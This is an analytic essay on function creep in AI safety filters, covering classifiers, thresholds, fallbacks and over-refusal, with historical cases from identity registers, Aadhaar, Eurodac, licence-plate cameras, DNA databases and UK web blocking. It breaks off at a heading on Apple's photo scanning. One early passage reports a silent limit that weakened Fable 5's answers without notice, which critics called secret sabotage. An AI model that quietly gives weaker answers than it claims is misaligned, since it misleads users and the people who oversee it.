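# Function creep in AI safety filters and the cost of widening their scope

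## How a safety filter works and what function creep means

A safety filter is an automated check around an AI model that can block, reroute or alter a user's request or the model's answer. Developers also call it a guardrail or a moderation layer. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run these filters to keep people from using their models for, say, biological weapons or cyberattacks. The same technique works on almost any subject a developer can describe, so a company can also use it to enforce copyright, contract terms or brand rules, or to keep answers on topic.

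Function creep is a critical term for the gradual expansion of a system beyond its original purpose. It is common in research on surveillance and technology regulation, which applies it to systems such as police DNA databases and face recognition. With AI filters, the worry is that people accept a filter because it prevents serious harm, and it is then used for other purposes that they never had reason to accept. The wider filter may also block harmless requests.

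### One request through a filter

A pharmacy student might ask a chatbot how snake venom lowers blood pressure, which is a harmless question. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites it as a case where useful medicine and dangerous knowledge overlap.

Before the question reaches the model, an input classifier scores it. A classifier is a smaller AI system that estimates whether a text belongs to a category such as "biological weapons". To build one, Anthropic writes rules about what falls inside and outside the category, uses them to prepare training examples, and trains the classifier on those examples. The filter blocks a question only if its score is above a threshold that the company sets. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the student's question gets 0.3, it goes through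 with a threshold of 0.5 but not with one of 0.2.

The classifier may score more than the question a user types. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on the Claude Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. A student can therefore set off the filter with text that somebody else wrote.

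If the question passes, the model starts its answer and an output classifier scores that too, since an innocent question can still lead to a harmful reply. This check can stop an answer partway through, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes.

The company decides separately what happens after a high score. The simplest action is a block, where the user gets a refusal or a canned apology. A block may come with a reason code, a label for the category that triggered it. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the code is "cyber" and a one-sentence explanation cites Anthropic's Usage Policy. A milder action is a fallback, where the filter sends the request to a less capable model. The student then gets an answer from Claude Opus instead of Claude Fable, along with a notice of the switch.

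A company can also weaken an answer without telling the user. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a silent limit of this kind on requests about building frontier language models, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Willison, 2026). Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and replaced the silent limit with a visible fallback.

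Warnings and account reviews can take into account more than a single request. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, customers who connect their own software to the model get a warning when violations across their account reach a certain level. The company may ban an account for repeatedly breaching its Usage Policy, for breaching its Terms of Service, or for signing up from an unsupported country. OpenAI's grounds for a warning are just as broad and include sexual content involving minors, spam, and the misuse of access keys.

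All of these measures sit outside the model. A model can also refuse by itself because its developer trained it to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained-in refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of abuse as separate layers of protection. A model's own refusal is easy to confuse with a classifier block. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that a developer's software receives both as a "refusal", and that the category label identifies a classifier block.

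The distinction matters for a filter's scope because a company can retrain a classifier without changing the model. Anthropic did this in August 2026 when it narrowed the biology filter on Fable 5, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. A company can widen a filter the same way, so a customer could find that the same model, under the same name, no longer answers questions it answered the week before.

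### Two kinds of error

A filter can make two kinds of error. When a spam filter sends a dentist's appointment reminder to the junk folder, that is a false positive, because the filter acted on a message it isn't meant to catch. When it lets a lottery scam into the inbox, that is a false negative. Lowering the threshold for marking a message as spam catches more scams but loses more reminders, and raising it does the reverse. Better training can reduce both errors at once, but for any given classifier, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

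Companies sometimes deliberately block requests that are very likely harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls these requests a safety margin. It launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. It argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This argument depends on the severity of the harm, so it would be much harder to defend a wide safety margin around a rule on brand names.

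False positives also affect some users more than others. According to Google's guidance for developers, its Perspective API, a tool that scores online comments, at first gave higher toxicity scores to comments that mentioned certain identity groups. Words such as "Muslim" and "gay" appear often in abusive comments, and a classifier trained on such data can treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. The broader term "over-refusal" covers every harmless request that the filter or the model refuses. Each category a company adds to a filter can cause more harmless requests to be refused.

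### Four purposes a category can serve

The pipeline works the same way regardless of why a company chose a category, whether that category is nerve agents or rival products. Companies' reasons for choosing categories fall into four groups.

A familiar purpose of a safety filter is to prevent harm. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes a filter that covers a narrow band of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

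A category can also help a company meet a legal duty. Anthropic checks uploads for child sexual abuse material by using classifiers and comparing files with the digital fingerprints of known images. In the second half of 2025 it reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. US law requires online services to report this material when they learn of it but not to search for it, so Anthropic searches by choice, and does so partly to prevent harm.

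Other categories protect a commercial interest. spokes-wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026), an outside summary of Anthropic's documentation, describes the category "frontier_llm" as covering the development of competing models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. Anthropic has given a different reason, the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build ever stronger successors. Willison found that reasoning "pretty science-fiction" and suspected that the limit served the company's own goals. Both purposes may be real, but an outsider cannot tell from the label on a blocked request which of them determined the category's boundary.

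The last purpose is to control quality. Google's Perspective API scores comments for threats and insults, and can also score them for being off-topic. An off-topic comment makes a discussion worse but doesn't hurt anyone. A business might want the same check on a chatbot that is supposed to answer questions about train tickets.

It also matters who sets the rule. The provider is the company that runs the model, and a deployer is a business that builds a product on it. Suppose a bank deploys a chatbot with the rule "do not discuss competitors". Few people would object to this commercial rule, because it applies only inside one product, customers can guess that a bank's assistant will talk about that bank, and anyone who wants a comparison can ask a different chatbot built on the same model. If the provider imposed the same rule, it would apply to every product built on the model, including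 a price-comparison service whose business is to discuss competitors. The deployers would not have asked for the rule, and their customers might not know it existed. Avoiding it would mean changing to another provider's model, which is a bigger step than opening another website.

### Koops's definition of function creep

The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, pointed out that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data ...". The definition is dense and easiest to follow from the end.

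A system's "proper activity" is what it is supposed to do, which may be far less than what it can do. A teaching note on digital ethics, *function creep*, illustrates this with a hammer, whose function is to hit nails. Someone who crushes a skull with a hammer misuses it but doesn't change what hammers are for. Similarly, a new use of a database is function creep only if it becomes part of the system's regular work, so a single misuse doesn't qualify.

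"Data-processing system" covers databases, camera networks and also AI filters, which take in text and produce a score. "Transformative" means that the change is one of kind. An email company that trains its spam filter to recognise a new type of scam is extending the job the filter already does. Training it to send a rival's newsletters to the junk folder gives it a different job, even though the folder looks the same to users.

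"Imperceptibly" modifies "transformative", so people may see that a system has a new use and still miss that this use makes it a different sort of system. Other writers read the phrase more loosely. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) paraphrases Koops as describing a gradual expansion "without an explicit decision". That is a different condition, because managers can make an explicit decision among themselves while nobody outside understands what has changed.

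"Therewith contestable" means that people have grounds to challenge the change because it is a change in kind and has gone unrecognised. They may lose the argument, since a contestable change can still be a good one.

Koops also asked why writers call some expansions creep and others innovation, given that useful technologies acquire new uses all the time. He answered that function creep causes concern partly because of the change itself and partly because nobody has sufficiently acknowledged it as a transformation that needs discussion. The word "creep" suggests something slow, stealthy and uncanny. People who use it are claiming that a series of small steps has added up to a change of kind, and are demanding the debate that did not take place. A neutral term is useful for the many cases in which nobody has yet made that argument. Here, "scope expansion" means any widening of what a filter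 covers or is used for. Lowering the threshold on a weapons classifier is scope expansion, but it is not function creep on Koops's definition, because the filter's job stays the same.

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Arif Kornweitz argues that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so function creep is normal for these systems. He objects to calling it an exception because that suggests a degree of control that nobody has. He adds that the possibility of a new use can do harm before the use exists. For example, when the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data company Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared reprisals from the government, which might suspect them of passing data to American agencies. The programme maintained that Palantir had no access to the personal data of aid recipients.

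The first part of the objection fits AI filters well, since developers can add nearly any category to a classifier. Koops's test is still useful, because even a routine change can call for a justification. Koops's remedy, regular review of what a system does with an argument for each change, is if anything more useful where changes are frequent. Kornweitz's other point, that somebody has to define the purpose against which everyone else measures the creep, is harder to answer. For an AI filter, the company itself usually defines that purpose. Anthropic describes the safeguards on its Fable models as redirecting or blocking responses "in line with our Terms of Service and Usage Policy". Hardly any addition would count as a departure from a baseline that broad.

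### When the word "safety" widens

A related term is concept creep, which the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 to describe how concepts of harm expand over time. "Bullying" once meant intentional, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It later came to include milder acts, such as unrepeated or unintentional ones, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also expanded to new kinds of behaviour, such as adults shunning a colleague, which he calls horizontal creep.

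Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safety" has widened in the same way. They start from safety engineering, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In discussions of AI, the word has spread horizontally to systemic injustice and the risk of human extinction, and vertically to lesser harms such as damage to emotional wellbeing. They do not judge whether this is progress overall. A broad concept helps people notice harms that a narrow one would miss, and it pushes developers to specify which harms they mean. But if everything is a safety issue, the word no longer guides anyone's work.

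Concept creep can make function creep easier, but the two are different. Fearnley and Habli cite researchers who want safety benchmarks to include offensive language and sexual content because of their possible effect on mental wellbeing. Once a company counts such content as a safety matter, adding it to a safety filter looks like routine maintenance. Concept creep does not explain a filter that protects a brand or enforces a contract, however, because the additions to the meaning of "safety" that Fearnley and Habli trace are all harms to individuals, to society or to humanity as a whole.

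### Three questions to ask of each case

Koops's definition, together with the dispute over baselines, suggests three questions about any widening of a filter.

1. Was the purpose stated? A published list of categories with a reason for each allows a comparison between what the filter was for and what it does now. A general reference to the terms of service hardly does.

2. Is the new purpose different in kind? A second class of weapon added to a weapons filter leaves the purpose as it was. A step from preventing harm to protecting a commercial interest changes it, even if the new category is tiny and the software identical.

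3. Did anyone openly decide on it? An open decision has an author, a public reason and an audience that could have objected. Some cases fall in between. Anthropic did disclose the silent limit on Fable 5, but, as Willison complained, it did so deep in the system card, the long technical document that accompanies a new model, and the users whose answers it weakened would have received no notice.

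## How identity, camera and database systems took on new purposes

Governments and companies ran identity registers, camera networks and fingerprint databases long before AI models had safety filters. Many of these systems were later used for purposes that nobody mentioned at the start, and official records often show when a new use began and who allowed it. The systems expanded in four ways. An identifier can become useful to every office that deals with the public, new bodies can gain access to an existing database, stored records can be used to answer questions that nobody had in mind when collecting them, and a system can grow in steps too small to provoke opposition.

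### An identifier that every office can use

The first of Britain's two national registers hardly expanded. In 1915 the War Cabinet wanted to know how many men were still available to fight. According to Agar, in *Identity cards in Britain*, the register gave a figure of 1,413,900 for England and Wales, after which politicians were no longer interested in it and people lost their cards. Sylvanus Percival Vivian, the civil servant who later designed the second register, saw this happen. In 1934 he wrote that a card with too little use of its own must draw a "parasitic vitality" from institutions people already depended on.

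The second register opened on 29 September 1939. Its three stated purposes were co-ordinating national service, national security and food rationing, and it soon held forty million registrations. Statewatch's *Identity cards in the UK* lists the seven details the National Registration Act required, including name, age, occupation and address. Vivian tied the card to rationing by requiring people to show it when they renewed their ration books, and this time people kept their cards.

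Eleven years later, thirty-nine government agencies were using the records. People needed the card to open a Post Office savings account or collect a parcel, and officials used the register to check pension claims. The register's staff were supposed to pass on personal information only in cases of serious crime or national security, but Agar found that they often granted requests about lesser matters. People outside government began asking for the card too. Egan (2014), in *Harry Willcock*, mentions a vicar who refused to baptise an infant until his parents got him one.

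The reasons for keeping the card changed too. After the war, ministers said they needed it to catch deserters, who supposedly could not get food without one. But cards were easy to forge, and no starving deserters turned up. Labour ministers then argued that the cards were useful for administration, which was not one of their three purposes in 1939.

It is hard to say who decided to widen the use of identity cards. Each power to demand one had a legal basis, but no minister had to defend all the powers together. In *Identity Cards*, from Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the MP Marcus Lipton asked the health minister, Hilary Marquand, who could demand a card. Marquand listed uniformed police, members of the armed forces looking for deserters or escaped prisoners, registration officers, food officers and Post Office staff. Lipton complained of a "most unhealthy and confusing extension"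 of the card's original purpose. Marquand replied that he was responsible only for the official who kept the register, and that how other people used their powers was not his business.

In December 1950 a policeman called Muckle stopped Clarence Willcock, a former Liberal councillor, for speeding in north London and asked for his identity card. Willcock refused. The magistrates convicted him but gave him an absolute discharge, meaning he received no punishment. He appealed, arguing that the wartime emergency was over and the Act had lapsed with it.

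Seven judges heard the appeal and ruled against Willcock on 26 June 1951. As the case summary *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle* explains, the Act was still in force because the government had never made the formal order needed to end it. Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, nevertheless criticised the police, who had standing orders to ask everyone they stopped for an identity card. He said that Parliament had passed the Act for security, and that using it for other purposes in peacetime "tends to turn law-abiding citizens into law-breakers". Within a week, the Metropolitan Police told its officers to demand cards only in exceptional circumstances.

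Willcock's protest changed how the police used the identity card and is popularly credited with ending it, but the government had financial reasons to abolish the card anyway. Bellamy's *Why no population register in peacetime?*, which draws on the files of all the departments involved, gives much more weight than the popular account does to money and to disputes over how to organise the work. Agar's figures also support the financial explanation. The register cost £800,000 a year, and even sympathetic officials valued its benefits at only £522,000 to £722,000. When the government abolished the card on 21 February 1952, the health minister put the savings at about £500,000 and 1,500 staff, according to Hansard (1952).

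The National Health Service went on using the number on the card to identify patients, since issuing new numbers would have taken time and money. This use was not among the three purposes of 1939, but it outlasted all of them. The minister told people without a medical card to keep their old identity card as a record of the number.

India's Aadhaar is a far larger identification system. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) gives each resident who enrols a unique number and stores a photograph, fingerprints and iris scans. When someone claims a benefit, the office sends the number and, for example, a fingerprint to the authority's database, which returns a yes or no on whether the two match. The government began the programme by executive notification in 2009, and Parliament passed a law for it only in 2016. The stated purpose was to get subsidies and welfare benefits to the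 people entitled to them.

Section 57 of the law was much broader. It let the state, companies and individuals use the number to establish someone's identity "for any purpose", under either a law or a contract. In March 2017 the telecommunications department also ordered phone companies to check all their existing customers against Aadhaar, and a change to the tax law required taxpayers to link their tax number to it.

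The Supreme Court sorted through these uses on 26 September 2018. In the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), the majority upheld the welfare scheme and treated each addition separately:

- It struck down the part of section 57 that let companies demand Aadhaar under a contract, because this would open people's biometric data to commercial exploitation.
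- It quashed the order to phone companies, because a departmental circular is not a law.
- It upheld the link to tax numbers, because Parliament had legislated for it in order to weed out duplicates.
- It ruled that schools could not require Aadhaar for admission, because schooling is a child's right and not a welfare benefit.

Justice Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole Act. The majority had looked at the uses one at a time, but he was concerned with what the number made possible. In his view, the Act had created an identifier that could serve any purpose, not just welfare. Once every database contained the same number, anyone with access could use it to link them and reconstruct a person's life. He also did not think the welfare provision was a firm limit, and Bar & Bench quotes his warning that "every conceivable facility" could be brought under it.

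Later events support much of his worry about scope. In 2019 the government introduced a bill to let people use Aadhaar voluntarily with banks and phone companies, as Supreme Court Observer notes. On 31 January 2025, new rules opened authentication to private companies in fields such as e-commerce, travel, hospitality and health. Under the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025), a company applies to a government department, UIDAI examines the application and the ministry approves it. Private use returned with the legal basis the court had found missing, and an approval step that section 57 did not have. The permitted purposes are still very wide and include "ease of living", which could describe almost any service a business sells.

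Aadhaar's scale has grown along with its scope. In September 2026, Business Today's *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access* (2026) put the volume at around 100 million authentications a day and said UIDAI was preparing for 250 to 300 million. By November, 300 organisations in sectors from hotels to gig work had signed up since January for a separate offline check, according to the Daily Pioneer's *UIDAI onboards 300 offline verification seeking entities* (2026). UIDAI presents this as a gain for privacy, because many businesses illegally keep photocopies of people's Aadhaar cards. That is a fair point, but the offline check also makes it easier for a hotel to ask for Aadhaar.

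The law forbids UIDAI, the authority that runs Aadhaar, to record why someone is checking an Aadhaar number. The Supreme Court's majority counted this "purpose blind" design as a protection against surveillance. The design does stop UIDAI from compiling a record of each person's dealings, but it also means that nobody can learn from UIDAI's records what people now use Aadhaar for.

### New bodies gain access

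Eurodac is the European Union's fingerprint database for asylum seekers. Under the EU's Dublin rules, one member state is responsible for each asylum claim, so officials need to know whether a person has already applied or been through another country. The EU created the database for this purpose in 2000 (Orav, 2017, *Recast Eurodac Regulation*), and it began operating in 2003. Asylum seekers must give their fingerprints.

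On 30 May 2012 the European Commission proposed letting the police search the Eurodac fingerprint database. EUobserver reported that access would be allowed only in specific cases and under strict conditions. It also quoted a critic, Den Heijer, as saying the plan would "effectively transform all asylum seekers whose data is stored into criminal suspects". That is an exaggeration if the conditions hold, because a search has to start from a particular investigation. But he had a point about unequal treatment. If a citizen and an asylum seeker both leave fingerprints at a crime scene, and neither has a criminal record, a Eurodac search can identify only the asylum seeker.

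In 2013, the EU adopted a change that allowed designated national authorities and Europol, the EU's police agency, to compare fingerprints with those in Eurodac. A post for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) describes the new "law enforcement purposes" as poorly defined.

Some limits survived that revision. When the authorities found someone living in a country illegally, they could check that person's fingerprints against Eurodac for an earlier asylum claim. According to EU Law Analysis (2024), the check was optional, and Eurodac did not store the fingerprints afterwards.

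Eurodac had one main purpose in 2000 and a second from 2013. A new regulation in May 2024 went much further. The title of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) alone lists five purposes: applying the rules on responsibility for asylum claims, resettling refugees, running temporary protection schemes, identifying people who are staying illegally, and answering requests from police and Europol. The EU Migration Law Blog's *The Transformation of Eurodac from an Asylum Tool into an Immigration Database* dates the start of the revised rules to 2026.

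Whether Eurodac's expansion is function creep depends on the definition. The database's purpose changed in kind, since finding the country responsible for an asylum claim is a different job from finding a burglar. But the EU's legislators made each change openly, in a published law, after a proposal that critics could attack. If function creep requires the absence of an open decision, Eurodac is an ordinary case of lawmaking. The weakness of that answer is that the people in the database had no vote in the decision.

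### Stored records answer new questions

Number-plate cameras photograph passing cars, and software records each plate as text with the time and place. Police forces buy these cameras to find stolen cars and the vehicles of suspects. The cameras have to record every passing car because nobody knows in advance which ones police will need to find. The records can therefore show where any driver has been, whatever the purpose of the search.

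Flock Safety, an American company, sells such cameras to police departments and neighbourhood associations. Departments can share their cameras with one another, so an officer in one state can search for a car in many others. The officer types in a reason for each search, and the system logs it.

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported on a police search log from Danville, Illinois, that researchers had obtained through a public records request. Nationwide searches of Flock's network include Danville's cameras, so the log contained searches from across the country. The reporters found more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with an apparent immigration purpose. Some officers had entered only "immigration" or "ICE", the initials of the federal immigration enforcement agency, as the reason. ICE had no contract with Flock at the time, but it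 got information from the network through police officers who had access.

Later that month the same site reported that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The reason entered in the log was "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety. Documents that came out in October 2025 showed that his deputies had opened a death investigation over the foetus and asked prosecutors about charging her.

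The network could already show where a car had been, so officers could begin searching it for new reasons without a new feature, law or contract. The town that paid for a camera to catch car thieves may not have known that it was also helping with deportations. Although a single search of this kind could count as misuse, thousands of them look more like routine use of the system.

The log was useful because it recorded reasons, which Aadhaar's database does not do. But an officer can easily defeat it by typing an uninformative reason such as "investigation", so a count based on the log's wording will miss some searches. The log became public only because a public body held it and had to hand it over on request, whereas a private company's internal log would have stayed private.

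### Steps too small to fight over

Forensic DNA databases store profiles, short sets of numbers that police can compare with traces from a crime scene. These databases have grown mostly by including more people and more offences. Dahl and Sætnan (2009), in *It all happened so slowly*, studied this growth in Norway, which expanded its database considerably in September 2008. They used government documents, parliamentary debates and interviews, and looked to England and Wales for a sign of where other countries might be heading.

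Their definition of function creep is looser than Koops's and covers any change in how people use a technology, especially any addition. This suits DNA databases, where it is hard to say when the purpose changed. A database of murderers and rapists is still a tool for solving crimes after it adds burglars, and then shoplifters. At some point it becomes a register of a large part of the population, though no single law made it one.

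Canadian police first used DNA analysis mainly for violent and sexual offences. But according to the annual report of the country's DNA data bank, quoted in the Cape Breton Spectator's *Back to the DNA Bank* (2023), more than 350 offences have qualified for inclusion since changes to the law in 2008. Better technology helped to justify the expansion, because laboratories had learned to analyse microscopic traces, which made DNA useful for crimes where the offender leaves very little behind. Canada's privacy commissioner's office warned about the expansion in 2009, after the main change had taken effect.

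In England and Wales, the police DNA database expanded to include people who had not been convicted of anything. A 2001 law let the police keep DNA from people who were later acquitted, and a 2003 law let them take it from almost anyone they arrested. *Affected for good or for evil* (Amelung and Machado, 2019) describes how the database quickly became one of the most extensive in the world, and how a court case reversed the expansion. The police had arrested a boy, known in court as "S", for attempted robbery in January 2001 and kept his DNA although he was never convicted. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, that keeping the DNA of unconvicted people indefinitely violated their right to private life.

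Dahl and Sætnan asked what safeguards could make function creep "governable", and the British reversal partly answers this. In 2012, Parliament passed the Protection of Freedoms Act, which limited what the police could keep. Skinner and Wienroth report in *Was this an ending?* that the authorities destroyed about 7,753,000 DNA samples.

Destroying the samples was important because it prevented anyone from testing them later for other purposes. A profile is of little use for anything except matching, but the sample it comes from contains a person's whole genome. If the police keep the sample, someone could later test it for ancestry or disease, even if a rule now forbids this, because the rule could be changed. The Act cut the system back but left the database in use.

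### What the four routes have in common

In each of these cases, the expensive part of the system was already in place when the new use came up, so the new user got a working system for little or no money. The British government had registered forty million people before the Post Office asked to see their cards, and the towns had put up the cameras before anyone searched their data for immigration cases. Agar describes a "seemingly compelling bureaucratic case" for using information that was already there. An AI company with a working filter is in much the same position.

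The people who benefited from a new use were also rarely the people it burdened. Asylum seekers did not ask for police searches, and motorists gained nothing from routine card checks. Objections therefore came late, from individuals with a personal grievance, such as Willcock or S.

The cases differ most in how openly people decided on the new purposes. EU legislators voted on Eurodac's, while individual police officers created Flock's by typing a few words into a search box. British national registration falls in between, with a legal basis for many uses but no one responsible for the whole. Openness did not prevent expansion, since Eurodac had the most formal procedure and still gained purposes at every major revision. But a formal decision did give courts something to overturn, as when India's Supreme Court quashed the order to phone companies.

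Even after successful legal challenges, the NHS kept the registration numbers, and private companies regained access to Aadhaar by another legal route.

Identity registers and DNA databases creep mainly because they store information that somebody can use again, so deleting the information is an effective remedy. An AI filter makes a fresh decision about each request, so deleting its records would protect users' privacy but would not narrow the filter. The company would have to remove the added category, which is technically simple. It is harder for outsiders to find out that the category exists, whereas a motorist in 1950 knew when a policeman had asked for his identity card.

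### The systems that nobody studies

These histories show how systems expand, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Because "function creep" is a criticism, a system tends to enter the literature only when somebody objects to what it has become. Nobody has much reason to write about a database that did one job for twenty years and then closed. Britain's 1915 register, for example, produced the count it was set up to produce and then fell out of use. It appears in Agar's paper largely because it contrasts usefully with the register that grew.

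Published cases can also understate how often systems expand, because some systems must have taken on new purposes without anyone finding out. If the Danville police had not kept a log, or if the log had not been open to a records request, the immigration searches it recorded might still be unknown. The published cases leave out both the systems that never expanded and the ones that expanded unnoticed, and there is no good way to tell which group is larger.

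To better estimate how often systems take on new purposes, researchers would have to list a set of systems at launch, record each one's stated purpose, and check years later what had changed. They would also have to count the systems that had not changed, of which there may be many. Without such a study, the record supports the conclusion that a system that can easily serve new purposes sometimes will, and that a stated purpose alone does little to prevent this, but not that it happens to every system.

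## How web-blocking and scanning systems were extended

Web-blocking systems are a closer precedent for AI filters than identity registers or DNA databases, because they block content rather than just store data. The main British case began with a system for blocking images of child sexual abuse. Film studios then won a court order to use it against piracy, and a luxury goods group later won similar orders against websites selling fake watches.

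### How Cleanfeed blocked a page

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that the internet industry set up in 1996, under government pressure that included a threat of prosecution. It keeps a list of web addresses that contain images of child sexual abuse. The list holds about 500 addresses at any time, and the IWF updates it twice a day (McIntyre, *Internet Censorship in the United Kingdom*, 2018).

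The internet provider BT launched Cleanfeed in 2004 to block the pages on this list. Arnold (2014) describes its two stages in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors*, a later judgment on web blocking. Every website sits on a server with a numerical address, and one server can host many sites. Cleanfeed first checked whether a customer's request was going to a server that hosted anything on the list. If not, the request went through. Otherwise, Cleanfeed sent it to a second stage, which compared the full web address with the list and blocked the request only if it found a match. BT could therefore block one page without blocking everything else on the same server.

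No law required BT to block pages containing abuse images. The Home Office had pressed internet providers to block such pages since 2001 and threatened to legislate if they refused. By 2009, blocking covered more than 98% of home connections. The list is secret, understandably, since a published copy would be a directory of abuse images. But McIntyre found that many providers also showed customers a fake error message when the filter blocked a page, which left those customers no way to know that the filter existed.

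The IWF's remit has both grown and shrunk. In 2003, again under pressure from the Home Office, it began telling its members to remove whole online discussion groups if abuse images regularly appeared there, although critics pointed out that most of the content was legal. It also reluctantly took on obscene adult material, extreme pornography and hate speech, but had given up all three by mid-2017. It left drawings and other non-photographic images off the blocking list, even where British law banned them, because it feared that including them would flood the system and undermine popular support.

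### The film studios' request

Newzbin was a paid service that helped its members download films from Usenet, a network of discussion boards older than the web. In 2010 the High Court found that it had infringed the film studios' copyright on a large scale, and it soon closed. An almost identical service, Newzbin2, appeared at the same web address, run by unknown operators outside the court's reach.

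The studios turned to BT, the country's largest internet provider. Section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act lets the High Court make an order against a provider that has "actual knowledge" of someone using its service to infringe copyright. The section had been law since 2003, but nobody had yet used it to make a provider block a website. The studios asked for the kind of blocking BT already carried out for the IWF. Under their draft order, which SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) reproduces, BT would comply if it used "the system known as Cleanfeed".

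According to the case note *NewzBin2* (2011), BT objected that its customers were using Newzbin2, not BT's service, to infringe copyright, and that it did not know of any particular infringement by any particular person. It also argued that the order would force it to monitor its customers generally, which EU law forbids. Mr Justice Arnold rejected these arguments, finding that BT knew its customers were among the people using Newzbin2 to infringe copyright and that blocking one named site did not amount to general monitoring.

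BT then argued that the judge, Arnold, should refuse the order even if he had the power to make it. BT said that only 70% of the site's content was film and television, that users could easily get round a block, and that a flood of requests from other copyright owners would follow. Arnold replied that a block was worthwhile even if it stopped only a minority of users. He did not expect a flood of requests, because the studios had needed two court cases and a good deal of money to get this far. He thought other copyright owners would save their efforts for the "more egregious infringers".

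The judge granted the injunction on 28 July 2011. Six days later, the government announced that it would not bring into force a separate power, which Parliament had passed in 2010, to block websites for copyright infringement. Britain therefore got copyright blocking from a judge's reading of an older, more general law.

The court's power came from section 97A, which applies whether or not a provider already has a blocking system, but Cleanfeed made the order harder to resist. *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*, a digest of the case, gives as one reason for the ruling that BT had "proclaimed its ability to prevent other abuse of its systems" and could not now deny it. A mailing list contributor, in *Sky blocks Newzbin, important legal and technical questions need answering*, called the judge's reasoning on proportionality "very thin" and thought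 it rested on the low cost to a company that already used Cleanfeed. That is one reader's opinion, but it fits with how the studios drafted their order. A provider with no such system could have objected to the cost of building one.

Not all internet providers used their child-abuse filters to carry out copyright orders. BT at first used Cleanfeed and later added a second system, which also ran its parental controls. Sky spent a six-figure sum on a system solely for copyright orders. TalkTalk kept its child-abuse filter only for that purpose and blocked pirate sites with equipment it had bought for parental controls. Once the court had accepted that it could make a provider block a site for copyright owners, the providers found ways to comply, sometimes by adding new equipment.

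### From films to watches

After Newzbin2, the providers stopped opposing copyright orders and only negotiated the wording, so judges granted most of them without a hearing. Film studios, record companies and the Premier League all obtained orders. The orders Arnold listed in 2014 covered 41 websites over three years. An unopposed application cost the film studios about £14,000 per site, and a monitoring company working for them had a database of almost 10,000 sites that gave access to copyright material. Arnold's prediction that cost would limit the number of applications was therefore about right.

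Arnold was soon asked to extend blocking from copyright to trade marks. Richemont, the group that owns Cartier, Montblanc and the watchmaker IWC, wanted the five main internet providers to block six websites that sold counterfeits of its goods. Parliament had never passed an equivalent of section 97A for trade marks, but Arnold granted the orders in October 2014. WILMap's *Cartier International AG v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd* explains that he relied on the court's general power to issue injunctions, which he interpreted in light of an EU directive on enforcing intellectual property rights. He also set conditions for such orders and, according to 11 South Square's note on the case, gave them an expiry date, or "sunset" clause.

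Between 2004 and 2014, website blocking expanded from images of child abuse to sites selling fake watches. In 2011 it began to serve a different kind of purpose, protecting a commercial interest. This is hard to call function creep under Koops's definition, because a judge heard objections to each change and explained it in public. But BT's customers, who had accepted or never noticed a filter against child abuse, had no part in either court case.

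### Hash lists of known images

Blocking a web address does not help when somebody copies an image to another site. Hash matching identifies the file itself. Software turns the image into a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of known images, so a company can check uploads without keeping a copy of those images. Changing a single pixel completely changes an ordinary hash, so many systems use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses an image. These systems count two hashes as a match if the difference between them is small enough. The IWF supplies a hash list so that companies can detect and block uploads of known abuse images.

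The same method works on terrorist propaganda. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a database that technology companies use to share hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material. GIFCT had four member platforms in 2017, according to its strategic plan (GIFCT, 2024). GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* (2025) puts the number at 33, including Vimeo, Yahoo and Patreon, a site where fans pay artists.

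Deciding what belonged on the list was harder. An image of a child being abused is illegal whoever posts it, but a video of a bombing may be propaganda on one page and part of a news report on another, with the same hash in both places. GIFCT has published an assessment of how to broaden the database's taxonomy, the categories that determine which material qualifies. It said it was considering this because it wanted a more varied membership and because extremist activity online was changing. In GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, a working group also proposed changes to the inclusion criteria to make the database more accurate and transparent. None of this is commercial, and because new extremist groups appear, a fixed list would gradually stop working.

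### Apple's plan to scan photos

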